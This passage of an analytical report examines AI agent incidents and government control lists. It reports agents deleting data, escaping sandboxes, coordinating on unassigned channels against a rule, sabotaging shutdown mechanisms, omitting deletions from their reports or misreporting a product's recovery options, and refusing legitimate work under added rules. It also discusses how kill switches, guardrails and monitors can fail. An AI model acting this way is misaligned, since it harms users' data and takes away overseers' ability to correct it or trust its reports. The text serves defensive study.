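The warning worked much better, especially for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where harmful sessions fell to 1 in 40. In the Replit replication, the warning was that the tests drop the live database. But a company that knew this could move the tests to another database. Warnings are more practical where software can determine the consequence automatically, as Terraform does when it lists what it is about to destroy.

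DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept taking the harmful step in 22 of its 49 harmful sessions even with a warning immediately before that step, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 15 of its 49. Only a limit outside the model would have helped in those sessions.

### The first step of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, according to Redwood Research. Wang and colleagues could not rebuild the flaws that let those agents escape, so they reproduced only the earlier step, in which agents began coordinating on a channel nobody had assigned to them.

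In one experiment, 70 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on tasks in separate containers. Half of them could not finish because the decryption key each needed had gone to another agent. When one line in a configuration file listed a shared message board, the first request for a key appeared there about a minute after the start, and 11 of the 35 agents without a key eventually posted a request. When the same line listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

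In another run, a rule forbade messaging other workers, and 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. This rate is higher than 11 of 35, but the two are not comparable because the run also included a sentence about scoring that was not in the reports. The rule itself probably didn't encourage posting.

Wang and colleagues conclude that builders should keep shared services out of test environments. This is sensible, but the experiment shows only that these agents did not look for a message board that nobody had mentioned. Hiding a channel from capable agents is no substitute for removing it, because OpenAI's agents turned a package service into a message board themselves.

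### How people answer approval prompts

Approval may not work as well with real users as it did with a simulated one. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless, but Anthropic also found that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them.

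A test with a known danger gives a clearer answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a study with 1,053 paid testers. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, explains that a research firm replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode, in which software decides instead of the user, would have blocked 89% of the commands.

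The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and were probably less careful than a real owner would be. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making auto mode the default. Willison accepts that people stop checking when they constantly have to approve actions. He points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks.

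People did better in a preregistered study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). When participants had to approve actions as the agent worked, they let through 96 of the 238 actions (40%) that went beyond its task. Each participant apparently saw seven such actions, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. Anthropic's design is closer to ordinary work, where dangerous requests are rare.

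An invented example shows how much the approver matters. Suppose an agent would cause harm in 25% of sessions, and every harmful action triggers an approval request. If the user refuses them all, as a simulated user might, no harm occurs. If people approve 40% of the harmful requests, harm occurs in 10% of sessions. If they approve 86%, it occurs in about 22%, only slightly less than without the control.

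Reviewers may also become less strict with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones, and the share of reviews requesting changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code could explain part of this. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval sometimes reflected fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A product that learns from a user's past approvals could therefore learn to allow actions that the user never really considered.

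Even an attentive user can't judge a request that doesn't show its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The Replit replication has the same problem, because a user who would never agree to delete 1,206 records might well agree to let the agent run the tests.

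Some designs reduce the burden. Anthropic added a sandbox that lets its coding agent work freely within set boundaries, which cut permission requests by 84%. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system that turns "always allow" into permission for a limited area. Before the test, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "always allow" just to dismiss requests, so limiting what it grants could prevent more harm than asking them to read more carefully. *Approve What, Exactly?* points out that fewer requests help only if the remaining ones concern the actions that matter.

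Approval offers no protection if an attacker deceives the person who gives it. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into starting the coding agent with a malicious prompt. When the company reran that prompt 25 times, the agent sent out credentials in 24 runs. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would work in such a case, but it gives no results for the same prompt with those limits switched on.

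### Two shipped products

A simulation leaves out the prompts, tools and stopping rules that commercial agents have. Wang and colleagues therefore ran ten replications of destructive actions in two commercial agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both ran with approval requests turned off.

Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, all in the same incident. The user's files were in Apple's online storage, and the computer held only empty placeholders. The agents copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. Neither product caused harm in the comparison conditions.

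In the Replit replication, both products stopped to ask for permission because of the code freeze. In the simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had wiped the records in one of three sessions. The product's own prompt or tools may have helped prevent this in the replication, but three sessions are too few to tell. Neither product deleted anything in the replication of the DataTalks.Club incident either. This is encouraging for users, but without any harm, the replications can't test whether a control would prevent it.

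### Squidbrake, Chronicle and Gensee

Other reruns answer narrower questions. According to Wang and colleagues, Squidbrake's makers replayed the commands from 12 real incidents against its rules. Such a replay can show that a rule blocks the recorded command, but not whether the agent would then have tried something else, because no model is making decisions during the replay.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a system that turns a recorded failure into a repeatable software test by replaying the model's recorded request and running the tool's new code on it. In one example, a customer asks to sell about $1,000 of shares, and the agent mistakes the dollar amount for the number of shares. The original tool sells 1,000 shares worth about $190,000, while the corrected tool blocks the order.

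Chawla and Koul tried six incidents, and for each one the tests failed the faulty code and passed the corrected code. They wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together and simulated the model's outputs, so this shows only that the method works as designed. They also made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, and the tests caught every change that let the recorded unsafe action through.

Chronicle could help a company check that a control still works after a software update. A full set of tests takes a few milliseconds and needs no calls to a model. Each recording covers only one input, though, so a spending limit could pass the test and still fail for a different amount.

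Gensee used a live agent to reproduce part of the sandbox escape that preceded the Hugging Face attack. Unlike Squidbrake's replay, this test let a model choose its actions again, but Wang and colleagues note that it covered one case and had no comparison condition. GenseeAI develops disposable workspaces in which users can review or undo an agent's changes, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents escape from ordinary workspaces.

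## Failures the lists miss and items that cannot be tested

A control list has a gap if harm can happen by a route that none of its items addresses. An assessor can find gaps by comparing incidents with the list and looking for any that no item addresses. An item is untestable if no evidence could ever show that it had failed. Incidents won't reveal such an item, so it can stay on the list for years.

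### Eleven possible gaps

The Cloud Security Alliance found five gaps when it applied its own framework to ten incidents. They were the supply chain, agents that raise their own autonomy, autonomy that spreads between agents, attackers' agents, and reversible actions with irreversible consequences. It also commented on training environments, which its framework does not cover.

A gap in one list matters less if another list fills it, so the table shows whether three other lists fill the Alliance's gaps: the joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies; the October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA; and Singapore's framework, as set out in LatticeFlow's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The last five rows are candidates from the wider incident record.

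| Route to harm | Closest item on the three lists | Does it fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or tampered components | Joint guidance: use only approved tools and versions | Yes |
| An agent raises its own autonomy | Joint guidance: agents may not change their own privileges | Partly: an agent can also use a credential it finds |
| Autonomy spreads between agents | Singapore: agents cannot pass on their authorisation | Mostly: a stop order may not reach sub-agents |
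| Attackers' agents | Joint guidance: track malicious actors and their techniques | No |
| Reversible action, irreversible consequence | Joint guidance: human review where errors are costly | Partly |
| Escape from a training environment | October practices, which are mainly about this | Yes |
| A hazard the agent does not recognise | Joint guidance: use only components the owner fully understands | Partly |
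| An agent misreports what it did | Joint guidance: check agents' reports against system logs | Mostly |
| Harm to outsiders | October practices: coordinate with affected parties | Partly |
| Backups within the agent's reach | October practices: clean recovery baselines | No: the agent may be able to delete the baseline too |
| Overspending | Joint guidance: limit agents' use of resources | Partly: an expensive, idle database breaks no rate limit |

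The supply chain is the Alliance's easiest gap to fill, but it matters which item it adds. One item in the joint guidance tells developers and vendors to check that outside components "originate from trusted sources and are up to date". The tampered release of the coding tool Cline would have passed that check, because the attacker published it under Cline's own name and it was the newest version. A company that updated promptly to comply would have installed it sooner. A neighbouring item limits agents to approved tools and versions "that are regularly verified as secure". That would have kept the release out until someone had checked it, but regular checks may still be too infrequent. When Wang and colleagues reran an incident in which a tool changed after the user had approved it, software prevented the harm by checking the tool at every call.

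The guidance also tells developers and vendors to "prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges". The same sentence bans unapproved delegation "without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains", and it is unclear whether this condition also applies to the ban on agents modifying their own privileges. If it does, an agent may raise its own privileges as long as the change expires and is recorded. LatticeFlow's version of Singapore's framework sets a clearer limit, that an agent may never have more permissions than the person who authorised it. But a company's founder can usually delete everything, so an agent authorised by the founder could be allowed to do the same.

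Neither rule would have stopped the agent at PocketOS, because it changed no privileges and used a powerful token that it found in a file. The closest remedy is in the joint guidance's appendix, which recommends replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when a job ends. If PocketOS had done this, the token would probably have stopped working before the agent found it.

### Agents that trust or attack one another

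Autonomy can spread when one agent acts on another's authority. In a scenario from the joint guidance, several agents come to trust a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker compromises a minor tool in that agent's workflow and can then approve payments. LatticeFlow's version of Singapore's framework addresses this by banning the transfer of authorisation, recording every delegation, and testing how one compromised agent affects the others. The ban would also have applied to an incident at OpenAI, where an agent treated another agent's "GO" as permission to attack.

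One item in the joint guidance could make the problem worse. It recommends approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions and adds a person only when the stakes are high. Several agents may catch a mistake that one would miss, but they are likely to make the same mistake if they run on the same model and have read the same planted text. The protection also depends on someone judging the stakes correctly in advance. If a company had classed publishing a software package as moderate-stakes, agents could have approved it among themselves.

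Attacks by outsiders' agents fall into a different kind of gap, because the lists are written for organisations that run their own agents. A company can restrict every agent it owns and still be attacked by someone else's. Schmidt Sciences' *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025), a workshop report, made protecting third parties from malicious agents one of its three main themes. The nearest recommendations in the joint guidance are about sharing threat intelligence, and they appear in a part on future risks.

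Ordinary cyber security already covers some of this. Hugging Face discovered the break-in by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI knew about it, and didn't need a special list for agents to do so. But services that agents call may need a way to recognise when the caller is an agent, which Railway's interface lacked when an agent deleted PocketOS's data. That requirement would have to be in a list that the services' operators read, perhaps a general security standard.

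### Undoing the action but not its effects

An action is reversible if someone can restore the system to its earlier state, but its consequences can still be permanent. For example, Railway recovered PocketOS's data, but the car-rental firms had still lost a day.

Both sets of government guidance that discuss reversibility apply it mainly to the action itself. Under the joint guidance, operators should classify actions by "potential impact, likelihood and reversibility". LatticeFlow's version of Singapore's framework gives deletion, external communications and payments as examples of irreversible actions. It does not list switching off a firewall for ten minutes. Anyone with the right access can switch the firewall back on, but an attacker may have entered in the meantime.

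The joint guidance partly closes this gap with its item on human review, which applies wherever "the cost of error is high". That wording covers the firewall if the person classifying the action considers what could happen before someone reverses it. An assessor can usefully ask what harm would remain if someone undid the action an hour later. Renaming a file would usually leave none, but a stranger could copy a published password within that hour.

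### Training environments and near-misses

The October practices cover training environments, where the Alliance's list has a gap. That gap may be larger than the known incidents suggest. Johnson reports that many researchers at leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred during the summer of 2026.

The practices also define a "near-miss" as an event that did not become an incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. By this definition, an agent's attempt to reach the internet could count as a near-miss if a firewall blocked it. NIST, NSA and CISA want organisations to set criteria and severity scores for near-misses as well as incidents. Consistent records of near-misses would give assessors examples of controls that worked, which incident databases mostly lack.

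### Hazards the agent does not recognise

Several agents caused harm during seemingly routine work, such as running tests in the rebuilt Replit incident. Many safeguards on the lists would not have triggered because they depend on someone noticing the danger. The joint guidance recommends that agents "stop and escalate issues to human reviewers in uncertain scenarios", but an agent that believes it is running ordinary tests is not uncertain. Approval requirements would also fail if nobody had classed running the tests as high-impact.

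An item in the guidance's appendix comes closer. It recommends that organisations use only components that the owner "fully understands", including the "possible external effects and processes that it may trigger". This would cover a test that recreates a live table. But Replit's customer did not know that his test and live apps shared a database, so he could have believed he was following the item. Few owners of complex software could meet the "fully understands" standard anyway.

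The guidance also recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding dangerous interactions in a system before anything goes wrong. An analyst who traced which programs could write to the live database would have had a good chance of finding the problem at Replit. But the agencies recommend STPA to security practitioners and researchers, and someone building an app by chatting with an agent is unlikely to carry it out. The platform could do the analysis once for all its customers, then remove the hazard or warn agents about it. In Wang and colleagues' reruns, warning agents about the hazard worked better than repeating a rule.

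### False reports and outside victims

None of the ten common items mentions agents that misreport their actions, but the joint guidance does. It recommends that vendors and operators compare agents' reports with system logs, flag differences between what an agent said it would do and what it did, and keep agents from writing to the logs. These items would help when an agent omits a deletion from its final message, as Gemini 3.5 Flash often did in the reruns.

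Logs would not have corrected the Replit agent's false statement that nobody could restore the data, because the statement was about the product. Another item recommends confirming the "accuracy of critical aspects against multiple sources", which would include checking Replit's manual. But that item is in a section for vendors and operators, and the person who needed it was a customer in the middle of an emergency.

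Parnes argues that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed. He co-founded Mitiga, which helps customers detect and respond to breaches, so he has a commercial interest in persuading potential victims that they need more protection. One of the ten practices does call for coordinating with affected parties, and NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend a channel for affected third parties to send in reports.

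The channel helps only victims who know what happened. Two of the companies whose systems Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, so they depended on Anthropic to find the incident and contact them. The joint guidance gives victims less, because its 108 bullets include no instruction to notify outsiders harmed by an organisation's agent. Its accountability items cover assigning responsibility, which an organisation can do without telling the victim.

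The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, considers the problem from the victim's side. One question in its self-assessment is whether an organisation's response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the organisation owes its customers. A company with a good plan would recover faster, but it would still have no right to the operator's logs unless a contract or law provided one.

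### Items without a threshold

Many items cannot be tested because they use words such as "appropriate" or "meaningful" without a standard for judging them. The joint guidance tells operators to assess the risk of each type of action and "apply appropriate safeguards". Two assessors could agree on every fact about the safeguards and still disagree about whether they were appropriate.

The October practices recommend mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity". A minute might count as rapid for a training job that runs for weeks, but not for a deletion that takes seconds. NIST, NSA and CISA also qualify their recommendations for single-use infrastructure and strict limits on network access with "where possible". An organisation without either can claim it was not possible, and the item provides no way to check.

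Vague wording can also give an item too much credit. One October item, "Abide by good engineering practices", is meant to prevent agents from exploiting poor security. After any escape, an assessor can conclude that better engineering would have prevented it. The assessor could therefore score the item as "would have prevented it" for every escape, even if it gave no one specific guidance beforehand.

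A threshold can be a specific kind of action instead of a number. The joint guidance's approval item includes the example "deletion of critical records", which is much easier to apply than "high-impact actions", although someone still has to decide which records are critical.

### Effects too remote to trace

Some items concern how an organisation is run. The joint guidance tells vendors and operators to "define legal accountability and risk ownership for agentic AI systems in policies" and to "upskill the organisation to build AI literacy". An auditor can check whether the policy exists and who attended the training, but it is much harder to show that either would have changed a particular incident.

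A board that is accountable for agents might pay for better security staff, who might find a shared database and separate it before an agent can delete anything. Each step is plausible, but an incident report rarely has evidence about any of them. The right verdict on board accountability is therefore usually "cannot be judged" rather than "irrelevant", because accountability may influence every other control.

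Researchers could test such items by comparing many organisations with and without the policy over time, if they account for other differences between them. Some governance items can also be traced when they name a decision, as the October item on executives pausing or restarting projects does. For example, an investigator with access to OpenAI could find out who approved restarting its tests in July and what that person knew.

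### Evidence that only the operator has

An item can be clear and still be impossible for anyone outside the organisation to test. The joint guidance recommends monitoring "all agent operations, including internal processes, not just the inputs and outputs". The operator can check this by comparing its monitoring records with a record of everything the agent did. Customers, victims and researchers normally have neither set of records.

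Companies' own accounts can also change. *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* (Kobie, 2026) reports that both companies acknowledged in September that their incidents had gone further than they first disclosed. An assessor who gave verdicts in August would have relied on incomplete facts, even if the companies had published everything they knew at the time.

Independent auditors can solve part of this problem, but people disagree about who should do the work. Johnson reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a small group of little-known non-profits, such as METR and Redwood Research. The critics ask why the companies don't use more established security or incident-response firms. Such firms have more experience of reconstructing break-ins, while METR and Redwood specialise in how models behave, and the OpenAI incident required both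 kinds of expertise.

Even the operator may not have the evidence. The joint guidance recommends "storage-efficient logging methods to manage log volume without losing critical information". This is reasonable because agents produce long and repetitive records. But someone has to decide what is critical before knowing what will go wrong, and the operator can discover a mistake only when an investigation needs the discarded information. In the guidance's procurement scenario, the records survive but look legitimate because the attacker acts through an agent that the company trusts.

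### The Stanford criticism of the Berkeley profile

A control may work only as long as the agent cannot change it. The University of California, Berkeley's profile for agents recommends automatic shutdown when an agent crosses a set threshold, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards to stop agents from bypassing either. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* objects that these controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address". The profile cites tests in which models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms 79 times out of 100 but, according to the article, does not explain how a shutdown mechanism would survive such a model.

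The article adds that stopping an agent may not stop the work, because the agent may already have given tasks and access keys to sub-agents that carry on without it. The joint guidance has the same weakness. It warns that agents can create sub-agents, but its item on "live monitoring and interruption" does not specify that an interruption must reach them.

Some of the profile's checkpoints for human oversight are triggered by how long an agent has worked unsupervised or how many requests it has made to other software. Stanford Law School's article also argues that the important decisions may come before the trigger. The PocketOS case supports this, since a single request deleted the database. But the article goes too far in claiming that agents do not work in discrete steps where a checkpoint could be inserted. Each tool call passes through ordinary software, which can hold it until a person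 approves. It is harder to guard against a series of calls that each look harmless.

The article's author promotes a competing catalogue of 48 controls. It includes approval before sensitive actions, a dry run that compares what the agent intends to do with what it is allowed to do, and limits on frequency and spending. These would act earlier than a checkpoint based on elapsed time. But the article describes the catalogue's kill switch only as an immediate stop that saves the agent's state and keeps a permanent log, and does not explain why an agent could not disable that switch too.

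An item becomes untestable when its wording includes this assumption. The joint guidance recommends "constraints and guardrails that agents cannot override". Suppose a company installs a guardrail and an agent overrides it. The guardrail was evidently not one that agents cannot override, so the company had not followed the item. By this reasoning, the verdict "was in place and failed" is impossible, and testing the list would never show that guardrails of this type fail.

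### The case for general wording

NIST, NSA and CISA have a good reason to write in general terms, since they expect new technical solutions to keep changing how organisations implement the practices. A list that named a particular sandbox or monitoring method could be out of date within months, and companies might keep using that sandbox or method because an auditor asked for it.

General wording can also cover failures that nobody predicted. The narrow rule about *git* commands at PocketOS did not cover the deletion, but a rule against any action where a mistake could do serious harm would have. Precise limits also do not suit every organisation. Requiring approval for every payment above $100 might be sensible for a small charity but would be unworkable for an airline.

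These arguments justify a general statement of what the control should achieve, but not the lack of a way to check it, because each organisation can choose its own limit, write it down in advance and test against it. LatticeFlow's catalogue has a place for such checks, which it describes as concrete evaluations that a control can pass or fail, but that part is still empty for Singapore's framework.

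### Three items rewritten as tests

The tests below use real items from the joint guidance. Their numbers and time limits are examples, which an organisation should replace with its own before testing.

| Original item | Action attempted | Expected result | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prevent agents from autonomously executing high-impact actions or outputs without prior human approval" | On a full copy of the live system, testers ask the agent to delete the customer table. They then send the same command with the agent's credentials but without the model. The approver refuses one request and ignores the other. | All the rows are still there an hour later. Each request named the table and the number of rows at risk. | Row counts before and after, the database's own log, and each approval request as the approver saw it |
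| "Use multiple independent monitoring systems that cross-validate agent reports and system logs" | An outside auditor hides ten altered runs among ordinary ones. In each, the agent deletes a marked file and the auditor removes the deletion from its final report. | The monitors flag all ten omissions within 15 minutes and wrongly flag at most 1% of the ordinary runs. | The auditor's sealed list of altered runs, and every alert with its time |
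| "Establish declarative safety contracts with constraints and guardrails that agents cannot override" | In an isolated copy of the system, the company's most capable agent spends 24 hours trying to perform one forbidden action. It has the same access as in normal use. | The action never succeeds, and the rules and the software that enforces them are unchanged. | Digital fingerprints of the rules and software, a log outside the agent's reach, the model's version, and the time it spent |

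The approval test sends the command without the model because a well-behaved model might refuse to delete the table or stop to ask permission, and the testers would not learn whether the software can hold a deletion for approval. The test would have exposed the missing control at Replit no matter how carefully the agent behaved that day.

Passing this test would not show that approvers make good decisions, because a company could pass with approvers no more careful than the paid testers in Anthropic's study, most of whom let a dangerous command through. The test also covers only the action someone thought to include. It would take a separate trial to cover running a test suite that wipes the same table as a side effect.

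The monitoring test lets an outsider check an item that usually depends on the operator's private evidence, because the auditor already knows which reports are false. The test limits false alarms because a monitor that flagged every run would catch all ten false reports. Ten runs are still a small sample, since a monitor that misses one false report in five would catch all ten about 11% of the time. The test also covers only false reports that logs can contradict, so it would not have caught the Replit agent's mistake about rollback.

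The guardrail test replaces "cannot override" with a claim that a test can disprove. It has to run in isolation, because the October practices recommend using AI systems to attack safeguards only where actions outside the test could not harm critical systems. If the agent gets through, the company records that the guardrail was in place and failed. If it doesn't, the company knows only that this model did not find a way through in 24 hours. The joint guidance also warns that agents may behave differently when evaluated, so an agent could do less in the test than in normal use.

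## How control lists should be revised

After an agent causes harm, the publishers of a control list can add an item about that failure, or they can keep a few general items and attach a new test to one of them. The evidence favours the second approach in most cases, though some failures call for a new item. Most of that evidence comes from rules for individual agents, so it applies to government guidance only by analogy.

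### Specific items, or general items with tests

A specific item tells people what to do. For example, a rule against leaving powerful tokens in files that an agent can read would have been easier for PocketOS's staff to follow than a general call for minimum access. Specific items also let organisations learn from other organisations' failures. Some failures expose a gap that testing the existing items would not have filled, such as the joint guidance's lack of an item on backups outside the agent's reach.

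A new failure rarely repeats the last one exactly. PocketOS's rule against destructive *git* commands, for instance, did not cover deleting storage. A general item on limiting what an agent can destroy covers both, and it still applies after a company changes its tools. Specific details belong in the tests. To test least privilege, a tester could leave a powerful token in a stray file and check whether the agent can use it. When that test goes out of date, its owner can delete it without revising the list.

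Each general item would need many tests. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, root causes explained only 18% of the variation in harm, far less than differences between individual replications did. An organisation that passes one test about deleting the wrong files could easily fail another. The general approach therefore moves the growth from the list into the tests. That is still an improvement, because software can run hundreds of tests overnight, whereas nobody will read hundreds of items.

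### Six weeks of added rules

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) examines what happens when someone adds a rule after each failure. Three AI agent tools edited the author's collection of notes and scripts daily. The author's policy was to add a written rule or a software check whenever an agent made a mistake that could plausibly recur. The study recorded 118 failures, nearly all within six weeks. The author responded to 23 with a written rule and 38 with software, and only corrected the affected file for the other 57.

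The same kind of failure recurred in 39 cases and did not recur in 8. The other 71 were too recent to judge or had unclear records. Out-of-date documentation was the largest group, with 48 failures. Of these, 13 recurred and none had clearly stopped for good. Each new check stopped one form of the problem, but another form appeared within one to nine days. After a check was added for files that must change together, the agents left counts out of date. After a check was added for counts, they left references to scripts that no longer existed. Only six failures were destructive or risky actions, so the study is better evidence about clerical errors than about the harm that control lists are meant to prevent.

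The added safeguards also caused failures. A command filter that searched for forbidden text blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command, and it missed the same command when an extra option came first. A background program meant to keep agents from editing old copies temporarily set aside unsaved edits 197 times, sometimes causing file conflicts while an agent was working. The command filter blocked 13 of 19 bulk deletions and all four attempts to overwrite shared history, but these counts don't show how many would have done damage.

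The rules grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. The author then cut them by about a third by hand, but by the end of the study they had grown by another 27%.

To find out which fixes still mattered, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five old failures with and without their fixes, three times each, using Claude Sonnet 5.5. Without the check on counts, the agent left a count out of date in all three runs. With the check, it kept the count up to date in both of the runs it finished. In three other tasks, the old failure never occurred, with or without the fix. These three results are limited evidence for deleting rules, because in one task the agent never reached the command that the safeguard blocks, and in another a written ban stayed in place in both versions.

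The fifth task produced no result because of an unrelated rule that told agents to put off side projects when a deadline was near. The agent took the date from the computer's clock, so the old deadlines in the replayed files looked imminent, and it declined the task in all six runs. A company that adds rules one at a time may not notice this kind of interference until it has many rules.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends that each rule list the model version that prompted it and a date for retesting. The 30 replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so expense is little reason not to retest, at least in a system this small.

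### Fifteen rules from 461 failures

Dai and Wang (2027; online September 2026) ran a better-designed experiment in *AGENTGUARD*, testing their rules on tasks they had not used to write them. They started with 642 recorded failures of coding agents, wrote rules from 461 of these, and kept 100 other tasks for testing.

Each rule states the condition and stage of work in which it applies, what the agent must not do, any exception, and what to do instead. For example, an agent fixing a bug must not change the test that exposed it unless the task asks for that. It should instead repair the code and rerun the test. After merging duplicates, Dai and Wang had 15 rules. These are instructions to the model, and no software enforces them.

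An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted each of the 100 tasks three times with the rules and three times without. Every task included one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action, such as changing unrelated files | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Planted problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
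| All feasible legitimate work finished | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work needlessly refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |
| Whole task done correctly | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The drop in finished legitimate work could be due to chance, but the rise in needless refusals is too large for that. The rules added only 2.5% to the cost of a run, so their main drawback is the refused work. How much work agents would refuse on an ordinary day is unknown, because every task in the study contained a planted problem. Two other limitations are that the three reviewers could see which runs had the rules and that every run used the same software project.

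Control lists could still use the same format. An item that names its exceptions and a safe alternative gives people a way to continue when the control stops them. In 29 of the 129 runs that the rules made safer, the agent also left legitimate work undone. Dai and Wang see helping agents continue safely as the main remaining problem.

### A new rule after each incident

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) automates the whole cycle. After an agent acts, the system has the agent check whether it caused an incident. If so, the agent contains the damage, repairs what it can and writes a rule that blocks similar plans in future.

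Researchers ran the same tasks in three rounds, keeping and refining the rules from each round. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 for a coding agent, from 67 to 5 to 2 for an agent in a simulated household, and from 8 to 1 to 0 for an agent using a web browser. Because the tasks never changed, these results show that the rules stopped failures from repeating, but they are much weaker evidence that the rules would stop new failures.

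Xiao and colleagues checked for false alarms with 50 safe household tasks that closely resembled dangerous ones, such as microwaving a potato instead of a fork. The system raised no false alarms on these or on 35 safe browser tasks, though the agent finished only 8 of the browser tasks. The researchers counted safe tasks that the system mistook for incidents but gave no separate figure for harmless plans that the new rules blocked. One rule blocks plans to copy files from system directories into users' folders, which would presumably also stop an administrator from saving a copy of a configuration file. The checks made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

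Wording that was too specific or too general also caused problems when Xiao and colleagues had GPT-5 write the rules for detecting incidents. For example, a rule about a metal fork missed other dangerous objects, while a warning that a microwave may cause a fire was too broad. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people need to check and correct such rules.

Dai and Wang turned 461 failures into 15 rules, and the 141 incidents in the first two rounds of Xiao and colleagues' experiment led to 26 rules. A control list with one item per incident would therefore be mostly repetitive. A new incident should normally add a test to an existing item, and lead to a new item only when no existing item covers the route to harm.

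### What incident reports must contain

Nobody can write a good test from a report that leaves out how the failure happened. Wang and colleagues at first saw no harm in 51 replications, 11 of which needed a product detail missing from the reports. In four attacks, for example, the product automatically displayed an image in the agent's reply, and loading the image sent data to the attacker. With the missing details added, 8 of the 11 reproduced the harm. Reports also rarely include the model's version, its standing instructions, the earlier conversation, or the tool output just before the harmful action.

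Three proposals would supply some of these facts. Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in a report from what a company should keep for investigators. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list 17 elements for reports of attacks on agents. Sidhu and colleagues offer a form that can be filled in in stages.

| Fact needed for a test | Ezell and colleagues | Pustozerova and colleagues | Sidhu and colleagues |
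|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | In the report | Not a separate element | Required |
| Instructions and conversation | Redacted in the report, complete on request | Full record | No field |
| Tool calls and results | Redacted in the report, complete on request | Exact calls and responses | No field |
| What the agent could access | Tools in the report, source of its credentials on request | Available tools, identity and chain of delegation | Optional description |
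| Controls in force | Risk measures, on request | Trust boundaries and permitted autonomy | Optional description |

Pustozerova and colleagues make the most useful distinction, between what an agent was able or allowed to do and what it did. Their form would record the tools available to an agent and the tools it used, as well as its intended and actual autonomy. In the Replit case, the form would have shown that the agent was supposed to wait for permission but did not.

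None of the three proposals has reporters describe each control, which is what someone judging a control list needs most. A report should state, for each relevant control, whether it was on, what enforced it, who last tested it and what it did during the incident. Sidhu and colleagues have reporters mark some answers as known, estimated or unknown. Questions about controls should offer the same options, so that nobody later reads a blank as proof that a control was missing.

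People reporting an incident will not know all this at once. The EU's AI Act sets a deadline of 2 days for reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California gives developers of the most capable models 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A first report can cover what happened and which system was involved, and a follow-up report can cover the controls.

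The evidence also has to be kept until someone looks for it. The EU requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a slow attack may go unrecognised for longer. Anthropic's January incident came to light only in August, when a log kept for just six months could already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or would be more serious, such as when an agent can make purchases from a user's account.

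### Confidentiality and liability

Companies have good reasons not to publish such reports. Logs can contain customers' personal data, trade secrets and details that would help the next attacker. Pustozerova and colleagues add that someone could attack a system just to force its owner to disclose secrets in the resulting report. Removing names does not fully solve this. Sidhu and colleagues note that researchers have recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data.

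The usual reply is to record a lot and disclose little. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest giving different levels of detail to the public, people reproducing the incident, and courts. To protect privacy, they would replace written accounts with categories broad enough that each contains several incidents. That protects the company but removes the details that Wang and colleagues needed. For example, nobody could rebuild an attack from a record labeled only "data leak through a chat product".

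Publishing the test instead of the log could satisfy both sides. An independent laboratory would read the full record in confidence, rebuild the failure with invented data and release only that version. Wang and colleagues already use only synthetic data, so a test can preserve the cause of a failure without a customer's records. The laboratory would still have to wait to publish until the company had fixed the flaw, and some tests would reveal too much about a product to be published.

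Liability is a harder problem, because a company that writes "approval was switched off" gives its customers' lawyers evidence they could use against it. Ezell and colleagues point out that legal uncertainty discourages full reporting and that developers have little incentive to share their findings. Pustozerova and colleagues reply with the example of European aviation, where the law requires certain events to be reported, requires identifying details to be removed, and protects the people who make the reports from punishment.

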